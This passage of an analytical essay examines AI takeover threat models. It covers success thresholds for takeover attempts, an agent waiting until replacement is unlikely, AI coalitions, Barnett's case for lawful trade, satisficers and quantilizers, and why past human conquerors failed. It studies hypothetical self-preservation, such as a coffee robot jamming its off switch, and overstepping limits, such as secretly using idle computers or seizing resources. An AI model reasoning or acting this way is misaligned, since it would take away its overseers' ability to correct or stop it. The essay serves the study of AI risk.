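If the system might well fail, or has only a few ways to succeed, each of the five factors matters again. Predicting what it will do then requires some idea of how much it stands to gain, how bad failure would be and whether it objects to the particular steps involved, as well as knowing that a takeover would have some value to it.

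According to an AI-generated abstract, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) considers this case, in which an AI system might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. The paper argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such systems than in very powerful ones, because an attack would be less likely to succeed and the system would have less reason to attack rather than cooperate. The system's decision depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the values of successful and failed aggression, which is the comparison in the formula above.

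A less capable system is both less likely to attempt a takeover and less likely to succeed if it tries, and these two probabilities multiply. Suppose the lowest chance of success at which a system would make an attempt is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A system with a 90% chance of success would then try with probability 0.9, so the chance of a successful takeover is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For a system with a 10% chance of success, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Reducing the chance of success by a factor of 9 therefore reduces the risk to people by a factor of 81. The exact figures depend on how the thresholds are distributed. If most systems were like the ambitious agent, nearly all of them would still try at 10%, and the risk would be close to 10% rather than 1%.

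An agent may also be able to wait. Suppose an ambitious agent has a 20% chance of success now and expects an 80% chance next year if it has not been replaced. Failure and replacement are equally bad for it. If there is a 50% chance that its developer will replace it before then, waiting gives it a 40% chance of success (0.5 × 0.8), so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 90%, waiting gives it only an 8% chance, so it should act now. A well-behaved system that expects to become more powerful may therefore only be waiting. Replacing systems often would make waiting less attractive, but it could also provoke early attempts, which would be more likely to fail.

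Several systems might also act together. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but probably only by relying on other powerful systems to check it. Those systems could cooperate against people, but they would need a way to coordinate and a reason to make a deal with each other rather than with humans. A deal would also divide the gains. If ten systems with different goals shared power equally, and each valued its share in proportion to its size, the ambitious agent's value for success would fall from 1 to 0.1, so its threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. Copies of the same system might not face this problem, because they are more likely to share the same goals and it wouldn't matter to them which copy was in charge.

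### Making cooperation more attractive

If contented agents are less likely to seek power, people could try to make AI systems more contented. The abstract of Shulman's paper describes two proposals for cases where it isn't feasible to build reliably safe systems. One is to build systems that people could satisfy with few resources. The other is to make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system would get from cooperating and from successful aggression.

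Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* develops a similar idea for systems that training has left with unintended desires. For instance, if a system wants a high score from an automated grader, developers could give it the score without changing the system. However, a system that gets what it wants anyway may not work as hard. Redwood Research also doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely, and thinks that systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control, even if their desires were easy to satisfy. One reason follows from the formula. Raising the value of the benign option from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the threshold to 99%, but a system with a 99.9% chance of success would still go ahead.

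Another objection is that an agent probably won't have only desires that people can satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of people, who want only so much oxygen, though most would go on improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it. A set of desires can't be fully satisfied if even one of them can't be, so a system with many complicated desires might always want more.

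The objection gives good reason to think such an agent will never be perfectly contented, but it doesn't show that the agent will take large risks. Suppose an agent gives half its weight to a goal that people have already fully met, and half to a goal that would take the resources of the whole world. Its benign option is worth about 0.5. If it would lose everything by failing, its success threshold is about 50%, far above the ambitious agent's 1%. Because the first goal is already met, the agent has something to lose, which discourages it from gambling. The objection is much stronger if the agent is almost certain to win, because it then has little reason not to act.

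### The argument from lawful alternatives

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that violent takeover is usually a poor choice even for agents that don't share human values. An AI system that wanted paperclips could seek the legal right to own its labour, sell its services and spend its earnings on an enormous number of paperclips. War is wasteful, and anyone who tries to conquer the world gives everyone else a strong reason to fight back, including other AI systems whose goals would suffer. Someone might also discover the plan early, or the attacker might lose. Compromise and trade therefore look better to any agent with some aversion to risk.

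Barnett expects there to be many AI systems, with no strong reason to unite against humans, so a future war might have AI systems and humans on both sides. He doesn't assume that AI systems will be weak, uncoordinated or kind. He also thinks that the opposing argument proves too much, because almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently taken away his power.

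*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion from examples in the natural world. It claims that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly end up cooperating, avoiding each other or being indifferent, and that there is no reason to expect humans and artificial general intelligence to be different. The second claim is harder to accept. Two powerful animals may avoid each other because each could injure the other, and if one became much stronger, it would have less reason to keep its distance.

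In reply to Barnett, one critic argued that early modern humans largely caused the Neanderthals' extinction, even though violence brought losses and risks for the humans too, peaceful trade was possible, and no single human controlled all the others. Barnett agreed that a more intelligent population sometimes displaces a less intelligent one. But he denied that this happens by default whenever the two have different values, and he doubted that Neanderthals were less intelligent. A single case can't show how often displacement happens, but it does show that the losses and risks of conflict aren't always enough to protect the weaker side.

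Suppose an AI system and humanity are competing for the world's resources, and each values resources in proportion to their amount. A war would destroy 30% of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. If the system has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 0.6 × 0.7, or 42% of the original resources, from fighting. Humans can expect 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Both sides would do better with any peaceful division that gave the system between 42% and 72%.

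Now suppose the system becomes more capable and its chance of winning rises to 95%. It can then expect 66.5% from war, and humans only 3.5%. Peace is still better for both sides, as Barnett argues, but the system has no reason to accept less than 66.5%, and humans would accept as little as 3.5% to avoid fighting. The losses from war give both sides a reason to avoid it, but they don't guarantee that humans will keep much power.

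The two sides also need to trust that a deal will last. If the system's chance of winning is rising, people may expect it to demand a larger share later and may prefer to shut it down while they still can. If the system expects this, its benign option is worth less and it has more reason to attack first. Good institutions could reduce this danger. Supporters of the lawful route compare AI systems to genetically engineered people who gradually join a society and take on roles in its legal system. They expect the legal system to get better at policing clever offenders as some of those working in it become cleverer.

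Power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense can also be lawful, for example when a system gets rich through trade to pursue goals that nobody intended it to have. Another critic of Barnett therefore thought his argument offered little comfort to anyone who worries about takeover itself. AI systems could lawfully gain most of the world's wealth and influence, then decide that humans use too many resources and lawfully reduce their rights and numbers.

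Barnett considers a peaceful transfer of power much better than a violent one, and not very bad in itself. He imagines silicon robots that behave and feel happiness and pain exactly as humans do. If it is acceptable for humans to grow rich lawfully, he sees no good reason to object when these robots do. His critic agrees about the robots' rights but thinks that the people who create AI systems have a further responsibility. The critic argues that anyone who knew that a nursery full of babies would one day have great influence over the world should take more than the usual care over how they were raised.

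## Whether a modest goal can lead to severe harm

An agent with a modest goal, such as making one paperclip, should resemble the contented agents of the last section, with little to gain from power and a lot to lose. But Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that such an agent might never stop building machinery, because it could never be completely sure it had met its goal.

### Four kinds of modesty

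People call a goal modest for at least four different reasons:

- It has a low target. The agent wants at least one paperclip, or at least a million, and has no use for more.
- It has a short deadline. The agent wants as many paperclips as possible by noon and doesn't care what happens afterwards.
- It needs few resources. To fetch a cup of coffee, a robot needs a few minutes and a working coffee machine.
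- The agent accepts "good enough". It stops looking for plans when it finds one with, say, a 95% chance of working. This concerns how the agent chooses, not what it wants.

A goal can have a modest target but still take vast resources to achieve. For example, an agent might want only to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on the pattern of the prime numbers, is true. It needs only one answer, but nobody knows how much computing that would take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that such an agent might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In Bostrom's version, it converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

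Another of Bostrom's agents wants a high reward signal, so it takes control of the signal and sets it to the maximum. This might require very little equipment. But the agent's goal has no deadline. It also wants the signal to stay high in the future, which gives it a reason to guard against any interruption. Bostrom compares it to an addict who has to secure his supply.

### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

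The argument is that the goal gives the agent an unintended reason to seek power, and that its pursuit of power then harms people even if it doesn't aim to harm them. In the Riemann example, the answer harms nobody, and all the harm comes from the hardware the agent builds to find it. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion". A low target limits the harm from the product itself, since one extra paperclip hurts no one, but it doesn't limit what the agent does to reach the target.

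A modest goal can fail to lead to severe harm in two ways. The agent may have too little to gain from power, or it may seek power in a way that does almost no harm to other people, such as using a spare server overnight without permission. The harm is severe only if the agent takes a lot of resources from people who need them.

Harm can also come directly from the agent's method. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs. Its goal is only to cure cancer, but its plan requires extraordinary power over everyone.

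### The agent that keeps checking

An AI told to make at least a million paperclips, rather than as many as it can, may still not stop at a million. Bostrom, who considers several such targets, argues that a sensible agent would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, since it may have miscounted. Each additional paperclip slightly raises its chance of having enough, so "there is nothing to be lost by continuing paperclip production."

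If the goal is exactly a million paperclips, the agent has no reason to make extras, but it can still doubt that it succeeded. It might even have hallucinated making them. It can recount the paperclips, inspect each one for defects, and build more computers to check whether it has overlooked something. A target of between 999,000 and 1,001,000 is easier to hit, but the agent still can't be certain it has done so. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the same chapter, describes an agent that wants only ten paperclips but always gains more from becoming surer that it has them than from stopping.

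This is true only if the agent gives up nothing by becoming surer. Bostrom's argument concerns an agent that maximises expected utility and already has a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody can stop it. He also allows that a special kind of motivation, or a penalty for wide-ranging effects, might prevent the problem. He concludes that people should distrust goals that merely look safe, because it is much easier to believe one has found a solution than to find one.

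More hardware would also settle fewer doubts than the example suggests. A few recounts can deal with a miscount. If each has an independent 1% chance of missing an error, three leave one chance in a million of missing it. And an agent that might have hallucinated a million paperclips might also have hallucinated the supercomputers it built to check them. To have a reason to take over the world, the agent must have doubts that only enormous resources would reduce. Bostrom can reply that a few such doubts will always remain, and that an agent with nothing to lose will act on even the smallest.

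### The odds that one paperclip would justify

An agent that still has opponents does have something to lose. Suppose its utility is 1 if a paperclip exists and 0 if not, so its expected utility is simply the probability that a paperclip exists. If it makes the paperclip, checks it and stops, this probability is 0.999. If it takes over the world and guards the paperclip with everything on Earth, the probability rises to 0.999999. If it tries to take over and fails, its opponents shut it down and destroy the paperclip. By the formula in the last section, the attempt is worthwhile only if

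p > 0.999 / 0.999999 ≈ 99.9%

The agent would be risking a 0.999 probability of having a paperclip to gain another 0.000999, so it needs odds of success better than 1,000 to 1. A 99% chance of success would be far too low, because the agent would have about a 1% chance of ending up without a paperclip, compared with 0.1% if it had stopped.

A more capable agent is more likely to succeed in taking over, but it is also likely to be better at making paperclips peacefully. For instance, it could make a second one. If each paperclip has an independent 0.1% chance of being defective, the chance that both are is one in a million. With a little more wire, the agent would have a 0.999999 probability of making at least one good paperclip, so the takeover in the example would gain it nothing.

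The calculation depends heavily on what happens to the paperclip if the agent's takeover attempt fails. Carlsmith supposes that the agent would be shut down and its paperclip destroyed. But people who defeated the agent might leave the paperclip intact. If the paperclip had a 0.998 chance of surviving a failed attempt, the success threshold would be (0.999 − 0.998) / (0.999999 − 0.998), or about 50%. If failure didn't endanger the paperclip, any chance of success would be enough.

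An agent that cares only about one existing paperclip has no reason to avoid shutdown, except that it could no longer protect the paperclip. A modest goal therefore makes an agent cautious only if failure would endanger that goal. Otherwise the agent might make a reckless attempt to gain power, which could do a lot of damage even if it was unlikely to succeed.

### A second motive, a cost or a deadline

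Even a guaranteed takeover would gain this agent only 0.000999 of a paperclip. If takeover required giving up something the agent valued at more than a thousandth of a paperclip, it would do better to stop.

Carlsmith gives the example of someone who cares about making a single paperclip and about spending the next week with their family. To take over the world, this person would have to leave home for a month of hacking and construction. If the week at home is worth 0.01 on the paperclip scale, they would lose about ten times as much as they gained, even if the takeover were certain to succeed and they had no objection to any of the steps.

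The second motive has to conflict with the takeover, however. An agent that wants one paperclip and one drawing pin can guard both with the same army. And Carlsmith notes that a sufficiently capable agent might take over without leaving home. This assumes even more capability than the original example did, though.

The most useful second motive would be some concern for people. Thorstad points out that a system that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be slightly misaligned, but wouldn't disempower anyone as a result. He describes two much worse flaws that might lead to disempowerment. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about another goal that the gains it can make toward that goal outweigh the harm to people. The paperclip agent has only 0.000999 to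 gain, so its goal is dangerous only if it is almost completely indifferent to people. If it counted human disempowerment as a loss of even 0.001, it would leave people alone.

A small penalty for using resources would have the same effect. If the agent lost 0.001 by using as much energy and material as a takeover requires, it would have no reason to attempt one. The designers would have to apply the penalty to whatever the agent's copies and helpers used as well, since otherwise the agent could avoid it by delegating.

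Deadlines work differently, because they remove the time in which power would be useful. If the agent cares only whether a paperclip exists at noon today, nothing it does tomorrow can help. Bostrom's problem still applies slightly, because the agent can't be absolutely sure that its clock is right. "As soon as possible" is not a deadline in this sense, because after Gallow's agent had delivered its quart of milk, it could still act on the chance that it had gone to the wrong house.

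A target that repeats every year is a mixed case. An agent that has to make exactly a million paperclips each year has a reason not to start a war over this year's count, because people might fight back and disrupt next year's production. But it also has a reason to avoid being shut down for as long as the target continues, which a one-off target wouldn't give it.

Real systems may not have goals as simple as these. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it said it would not, because of the unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model understood what the instruction had left out, but weaker evidence about how an agent would act, since a system can describe people's wishes accurately without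 sharing them.

Training can also produce a goal that the designers did not intend. In an experiment Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent can only open as many chests as there are, but it could in principle go on wanting more keys forever. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less common as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He also notes that many known examples involve very simple systems.

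### Smaller acts

Russell argues more simply that even a modest goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself. A robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead." He needs to assume only that somebody might switch the robot off on the way, not that the robot is uncertain about what it has done.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of this in a busy office, so the robot's benign option is worth 0.8. The robot could jam the cover of its off switch, which would raise its chance of delivering the coffee to 99%. If someone noticed, they would free the cover and let the robot continue, with a 75% chance of delivery. An agent working on the Riemann hypothesis might face a similar choice. It has a 50% chance of finding the answer with its own computers and a 60% chance if it secretly uses some idle ones. If it got caught, it would lose a little time, lowering its chance to 48%. The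 table uses invented numbers to compare these acts with attempts at takeover.

| Agent and act | Success | Best benign option | Failure | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent takes over the world | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Coffee robot takes over the world | 0.999 | 0.8 | 0 | 80% |
| Coffee robot jams its off switch | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 21% |
| Riemann agent takes over the world | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 53% |
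| Riemann agent uses idle computers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 17% |

As in the last section, the smaller acts need much less certainty, and they also need much less capability. Carlsmith jokes about a robot that must be "god emperor" to fetch the coffee. That would take far more capability than jamming a switch, which any robot with a working arm could do.

The Riemann agent has a lower threshold for takeover than the paperclip agent because it is much less likely to meet its goal peacefully. Neither agent can get a utility above 1, however much power it has, so the most it can gain is the difference between 1 and the utility of its benign option. A modest goal keeps this difference small only if the goal is easy for the agent to meet. If a narrow task is very hard or impossible, as some of the hacking problems in OpenAI's July 2026 test were, an agent may be able to gain nearly all of its possible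 utility by going beyond its instructions.

The harm from a smaller act, such as disabling an off switch, depends on what the system controls. People most need the switch when something else has gone wrong. If one coffee robot malfunctions after jamming its switch, someone can still contain it by holding a door shut. But if a program running a hospital's power supply has jammed its switch, or a million copies of the robot have jammed theirs, an otherwise minor fault could become serious before anyone regains control.

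The robot's reason to avoid shutdown ends when it has safely delivered the coffee. Russell and his collaborators have proposed a way to weaken that reason before then. The machine would pursue what the person wants while remaining uncertain what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, the machine treats this as evidence that it has misunderstood and lets the person switch it off. This works only as long as the machine believes that the person is a better judge than it is of whether it should continue.

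### Taking resources from places an agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their mathematical model to test whether an agent with no interest in people would leave them alone. They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, the agent chooses what to do in each region. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some are possible only with resources from elsewhere. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there.

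A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that yields new resources and returns everything the agent put in. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but eventually produce more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about a region to which the agent is indifferent, or nearly so:

- If a cheap lunch there fits with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan involves taking resources from the region.
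- If the extra resources would let the agent achieve a strictly higher score elsewhere, every best plan involves taking them.
- If the agent does care about the region, every best plan still involves taking them when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of six bits, and people live in one of them. The agent cares only about the other region, where every bit starts at 0 and it wants as many 1s as possible. If it used only its own region, it could burn three bits and change the other three to 1s, for a score of 3. If it burns the six bits in the people's region instead, it can change all six of its own and score 6. It therefore destroys the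 people's region, even though it has no hostility toward them.

The result changes if the agent wants only a single 1. It can burn one bit in its own region, change another, and be finished. It could also burn one of the people's bits, but it would gain nothing by doing so. The first result therefore covers goals that the agent can fully satisfy without outside resources, but the other two do not.

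Bostrom would say that a real agent is never certain it has finished. The model leaves out this uncertainty, because its agent always knows what its actions will do. If the score represented the probability of having met the goal, and more resources always raised that probability, the agent would again take more resources. But the third result would then also protect people, because even a slight preference for leaving their region alone would outweigh the tiny gain from taking its resources. People still might not get what they want, because an agent that cares about a region may rearrange it to suit its own preferences. In the toy universe, the agent changes or burns nearly every 0 it finds in such a region.

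Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answer the suggestion that powerful agents would ignore the Earth because there is so much more energy in space. They reply that an agent can take energy from both. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and they think collecting it would probably be worth the effort. This reply is strong if the agent can always use more energy, but much weaker if its goal is modest, because an agent that already has enough energy needs neither source.

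Their "cheap lunches" also carry no risk. The model accounts for people who might resist only through the agent's perfect knowledge of what its actions will bring about. It therefore describes the kind of agent Bostrom had in mind, one that can take what it wants.

### Agents that settle for good enough

If the problem is that an agent always seeks the best plan, designers could build one that accepts an adequate plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", or carry out any plan whose expected utility passes a certain level.

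Bostrom objects that an agent that accepts the first adequate plan it finds may not choose a sensible one. An agent that needs a 95% chance of making a million paperclips might build a factory. But if it first thought of the plan with the highest possible chance of success, which involves building infrastructure without limit, it would accept that plan instead.

In one respect, a satisficer could be more dangerous than a maximiser with the same modest goal. Suppose the goal is to have one paperclip, and a takeover plan would give the agent a 96% chance of achieving it, while making a paperclip and stopping would give it a 99.9% chance. A maximiser would reject the takeover because it is less likely to succeed, but a satisficer that requires only a 95% chance would accept whichever plan it found first, even if that was the takeover.

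The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a further problem in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. If U is the agent's utility, then in general

E[U if an agent that maximises U exists] ≥ E[U if an agent that satisfices U exists]

A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, so a satisficer can easily reach its required level by turning itself into a maximiser or building one to do the work. The objection grows stronger with capability, because the satisficer must be able to reprogram itself or build another agent to do this.

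A commenter on the post gave an example in which the satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its goal. A game-show contestant wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. If she became a maximiser, she would wait for the 10, which would raise her expected prize to 9. Another commenter replied that she wouldn't need to change if she chose a plan for the whole game in advance instead of judging each offer separately.

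Much of the discussion was about what satisfies the agent. An agent that requires an expected total of 9 paperclips would accept a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips, because the expected total is 10, even though it would almost certainly get none. If paperclips beyond the ninth are instead worth nothing to the agent, it would reject the gamble, but it would be maximising a goal with a low target and would have Bostrom's problem of never being sure that it had enough. Armstrong accepted that "satisficer" could mean either kind of agent, and that the first tends to become a maximiser while the second already is one.

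His argument shows that a satisficer might choose to become a maximiser, but not that it is likely to. Many other plans would also be good enough, and a small request might succeed because nobody would bother to resist it. Predicting what the agent would do requires knowing the order in which it considers its plans, which the word "satisficer" doesn't specify.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

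Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantilizer that does specify how the agent picks a plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a collection of plans with known probabilities, such as the plans people would use. It ranks them by utility, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among those at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

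No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people. Suppose one in a million of the ways people would get a paperclip leads to disaster. If the quantilizer chooses from the top 10%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000. If it chooses from the top 0.1%, the limit rises to one in 1,000. At q = 1 the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser and the guarantee disappears. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility if no plan may become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was originally.

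Quantilization suits modest goals best. Most plans for getting a paperclip would work, so an agent could choose at random from the top half of plans and at most double the risk of choosing from all of them. But if only one human attempt in a billion would settle the Riemann hypothesis, the agent would have to choose from roughly the top billionth of plans. The risk could then be up to about a billion times higher, so the limit would be meaningless.

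Long plans also cause a problem, because an agent that chooses each of ten steps separately from the top half of its options can be 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as people to carry out a particular sequence. Applying the limit to the whole plan avoids this, but designers then need to know how likely people would be to carry out each complete plan.

However capable the agent, a better ranking can't multiply a plan's probability by more than 1/q. But greater capability may change what the plan does. Some rash plans are fairly harmless only because the people who try them fail, and a much more capable agent might succeed with the same plan.

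## Why no human has ruled the world

No person or state has ever ruled the world. Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Napoleon each conquered an enormous territory, but most of humanity lived outside it. This history may not be good evidence that a more capable AI system would also fail to rule the world.

To infer that an AI system will not rule the world because no human has, one must assume that something stopped people or deterred them from trying, and that the same thing would apply to a much more capable system. Suppose 50 serious attempts at the widest possible conquest have all failed. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the next attempt a 1 in 52 chance of success, or about 2%. But the rule assumes that the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, and whether an AI system's attempt would resemble them is in dispute.

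If a small lead over one's rivals were enough to take over the world, somebody would probably have done it by now, so the historical record is evidence against that possibility. It is much less useful for deciding whether domination is impossible for any agent or only for agents with human limits, because nobody would have succeeded in either case. Suppose these three possibilities start out equally likely, and there was only a 10% chance that nobody would have ruled the world by now if a small lead were enough. Given that nobody has, the probability that a small lead is enough falls from 33% to about 5%, and the other two rise to about 48% each.

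The relevant historical record is also shorter than it looks, because no conqueror before about 1500 could have ruled the world. Until then, nobody knew where all the inhabited continents were.

Perhaps no human has ruled the world because few people wanted to, or perhaps because those who tried were too weak. The first explanation applies only to AI systems with similar goals, and the second only to those with similar limits.

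### Who wanted it

Most people surely find world domination unappealing, as Thorstad remarks, but one ambitious person could be enough to bring it about. If only one person in a million wanted to rule the world, about 8,000 such people would be alive today. Almost none of them will ever command an army, so their failure is very little evidence of what a more capable agent could do.

People and states that already have a lot of power are better evidence. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because this would be useful for many different goals. In an April 2024 comment, Barnett objected that powerful countries also have goals that differ from everyone else's, yet they don't try to take over the world. He attributes this more to the losses from war than to morality, since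 a standard economic model assumes people care nothing for strangers and still rarely predicts that war will be the normal state.

Barnett also considers the reply that no human group has ever been able to take over. He points out that it is easy to pick out a set of people who control more than 99% of the world's wealth and could take over if they united. They don't, largely because they aren't coordinated. But this weakens his case about motive. People who can't act together don't have the means to take over, so their failure to try isn't evidence that an agent with the means would hold back.

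Dung replied that a single, coordinated human agent with enough power and no concern for other people's freedom or welfare would plausibly try to take control of humanity. If the agent were less united or less indifferent, he thought its behaviour would be hard to predict. Another participant doubted that the economics of war could settle the question. In the simplest models, rational rivals always negotiate, and economists disagree about why they sometimes fight. The participant thought people's concern for each other must explain some of the present peace. Barnett answered that people presumably had as much empathy in 1500, when war was more common, and that they may fight less now because they are richer and have more to lose.

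Many political scientists would dispute that the ambition to rule the world is rare. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) starts from the standard view that states seek power to make themselves secure, and therefore often expand. On one influential version of this view, every great power tries to dominate its own region. For many ancient states, that region was the whole world they dealt with.

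Bostrom takes up a rarer case, an agent that already has a decisive strategic advantage and must decide whether to use it. According to a summary of his argument by the AI researcher Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, he concludes that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to become a singleton. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the same chapter, quotes his list of reasons for holding back. Each of them is easy to recognise in people:

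- Bounded or non-aggregative utility functions. If an agent's utility is bounded, there is a limit to how good things can get for it, and a president with wealth, safety and respect may already be near that limit. If it is non-aggregative, value doesn't simply add up, so ruling a hundred countries needn't be a hundred times as good as ruling one.
- Non-maximising decision rules. A government may refuse to start an unprovoked war without ever calculating whether it would pay.
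- Confusion and uncertainty. Leaders may not know that they have a decisive advantage, or how long it will last.
- Coordination problems. The advantage may belong to a country whose generals, ministers and voters want different things.
- The costs of a takeover, which include the lives of one's own soldiers and the destruction of much of what one hoped to win.

Some of these reasons could restrain a machine too, and the blog summary presents them that way. For example, an AI system with a modest goal has a bounded utility function. But a single system with one consistent goal would have fewer coordination problems than a government, so there is good reason to expect it to use an advantage that people would leave unused.

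### What limits a conqueror

A human conqueror has one body and a short life. Alexander invaded the Persian Empire in 334 BCE and had conquered most of it within four years. He died in 323 BCE at 32, without an adult heir, and his generals fought over his empire for decades.

Alexander also depended on other people. In 326 BCE his soldiers, exhausted after eight years of campaigning, refused to march further into India, and he had to turn back. Every ruler has this problem, because one person can't guard borders, collect taxes and arrest rebels in a thousand places at once. Even very loyal followers don't solve it. If a plan needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of obeying, the chance that they all obey is only about 37%. A ruler can make plans that still work if a few people refuse, but those plans need more people, any one of whom might betray them.

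Distance makes followers harder to control. Kaufman and colleagues observe that rulers can control more territory when people and messages travel faster, and that empires have grown larger and more stable when their rulers found better ways to administer them. They also discuss the "loss-of-strength gradient", the tendency of a state's power to weaken with distance from home.

A conqueror must then hold the territory he takes. Some ancient empires were much better than others at turning conquered land into more money and soldiers. People who are strongly attached to a local identity resist more fiercely and rebel more often. If it takes one soldier to control every 50 unwilling people, ruling eight billion of them would take 160 million soldiers, any of whom could refuse orders.

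Finally, rivals can combine against a conqueror or copy whatever made him strong. Barnett points out that inventing the gun doesn't make anyone very powerful once other people have guns too. In a contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly argues that new technologies usually spread across the world, or at least throughout a country or wartime alliance, and that a small group with a lead will normally do further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

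One reader objected that the team wouldn't need to match the whole economy, because it could concentrate on defeating the world's armies or steal from others faster than they could produce. Christiano replied that stealing works only for a group that is better at it than everyone else, and that a very successful firm is more likely to have its assets seized by governments than to start seizing theirs. The history of conquest supports both views. Small groups have sometimes won by attacking a weak point, but usually against opponents who had never faced their weapons or methods.

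### The Mongol Empire

Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206. By 1279, when his grandson Kublai completed the conquest of southern China, the family ruled about 24 million square kilometres, roughly a sixth of the Earth's land. The family's ambitions extended further. In 1246 the Great Khan Güyük had sent Pope Innocent IV a letter ordering him to come in person and submit.

In April 1241, Mongol forces destroyed a Polish army and a Hungarian one within two days of each other. They withdrew the following year, and historians still disagree about why. The traditional explanation is that the commanders went back to help choose a successor to the Great Khan Ögedei, who had died in December 1241. Some historians instead emphasise poor pasture, wet weather or Hungary's stone castles.

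The death of the Great Khan Möngke in 1259 did clearer damage to the Mongol Empire. His brother Hülegü took most of his troops out of Syria, and in September 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt defeated those who remained. Two other brothers, Kublai and Ariq Böke, fought each other for the throne until 1264. By then Hülegü was also at war with his cousin Berke, and the empire was breaking up into four states.

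Slow messages made it difficult for one government to rule such an area even in peacetime. The Mongols had an excellent relay system, with fresh horses waiting at stations along the roads. But Hungary is about 6,000 kilometres from the Mongol capital, Karakorum, so a message travelling 200 kilometres a day took a month to arrive, and the reply took another month.

The Mongol Empire broke up because its rulers died and their relatives disagreed about who should succeed them. No broad coalition ever formed against it. An immortal ruler would have avoided the succession disputes but would still have had trouble invading by sea. Kublai Khan's invasions of Japan failed in 1274 and 1281, and storms wrecked much of both fleets.

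### Napoleon

Napoleon took power in France in 1799, and by 1810 he ruled or dominated most of Europe west of Russia. He could not conquer Britain, because its navy had beaten the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805.

His other rivals were slow to unite against him. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. It fought him the next year, and he crushed its army before Russian help could arrive. Prussia and Austria even supplied troops when he invaded Russia in 1812.

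That invasion ruined him. He sent about 600,000 men into Russia during the campaign, and most of them died, deserted or were captured. Another 200,000 or more were tied down in Spain, where the population had been in revolt since 1808 and his marshals quarrelled while he sent them outdated orders from Paris. Prussia had meanwhile reformed its army, partly on the French model. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden finally fought together at Leipzig in October 1813, with more than 300,000 soldiers against Napoleon's fewer than 200,000.

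The coalition entered Paris at the end of March 1814. Napoleon wanted to fight on, but his marshals told him that the army would not march, and he abdicated within days. He returned to power in March 1815 and lost it for good after Waterloo in June.

Of the four cases, Napoleon's career best supports the view that rivals will stop anyone who becomes too strong. But his rivals took more than a decade to stop him, and they succeeded only after he had destroyed his own best army. They had also learned how he fought by losing to him, which helped because they could fight in much the same way.

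### The American nuclear monopoly

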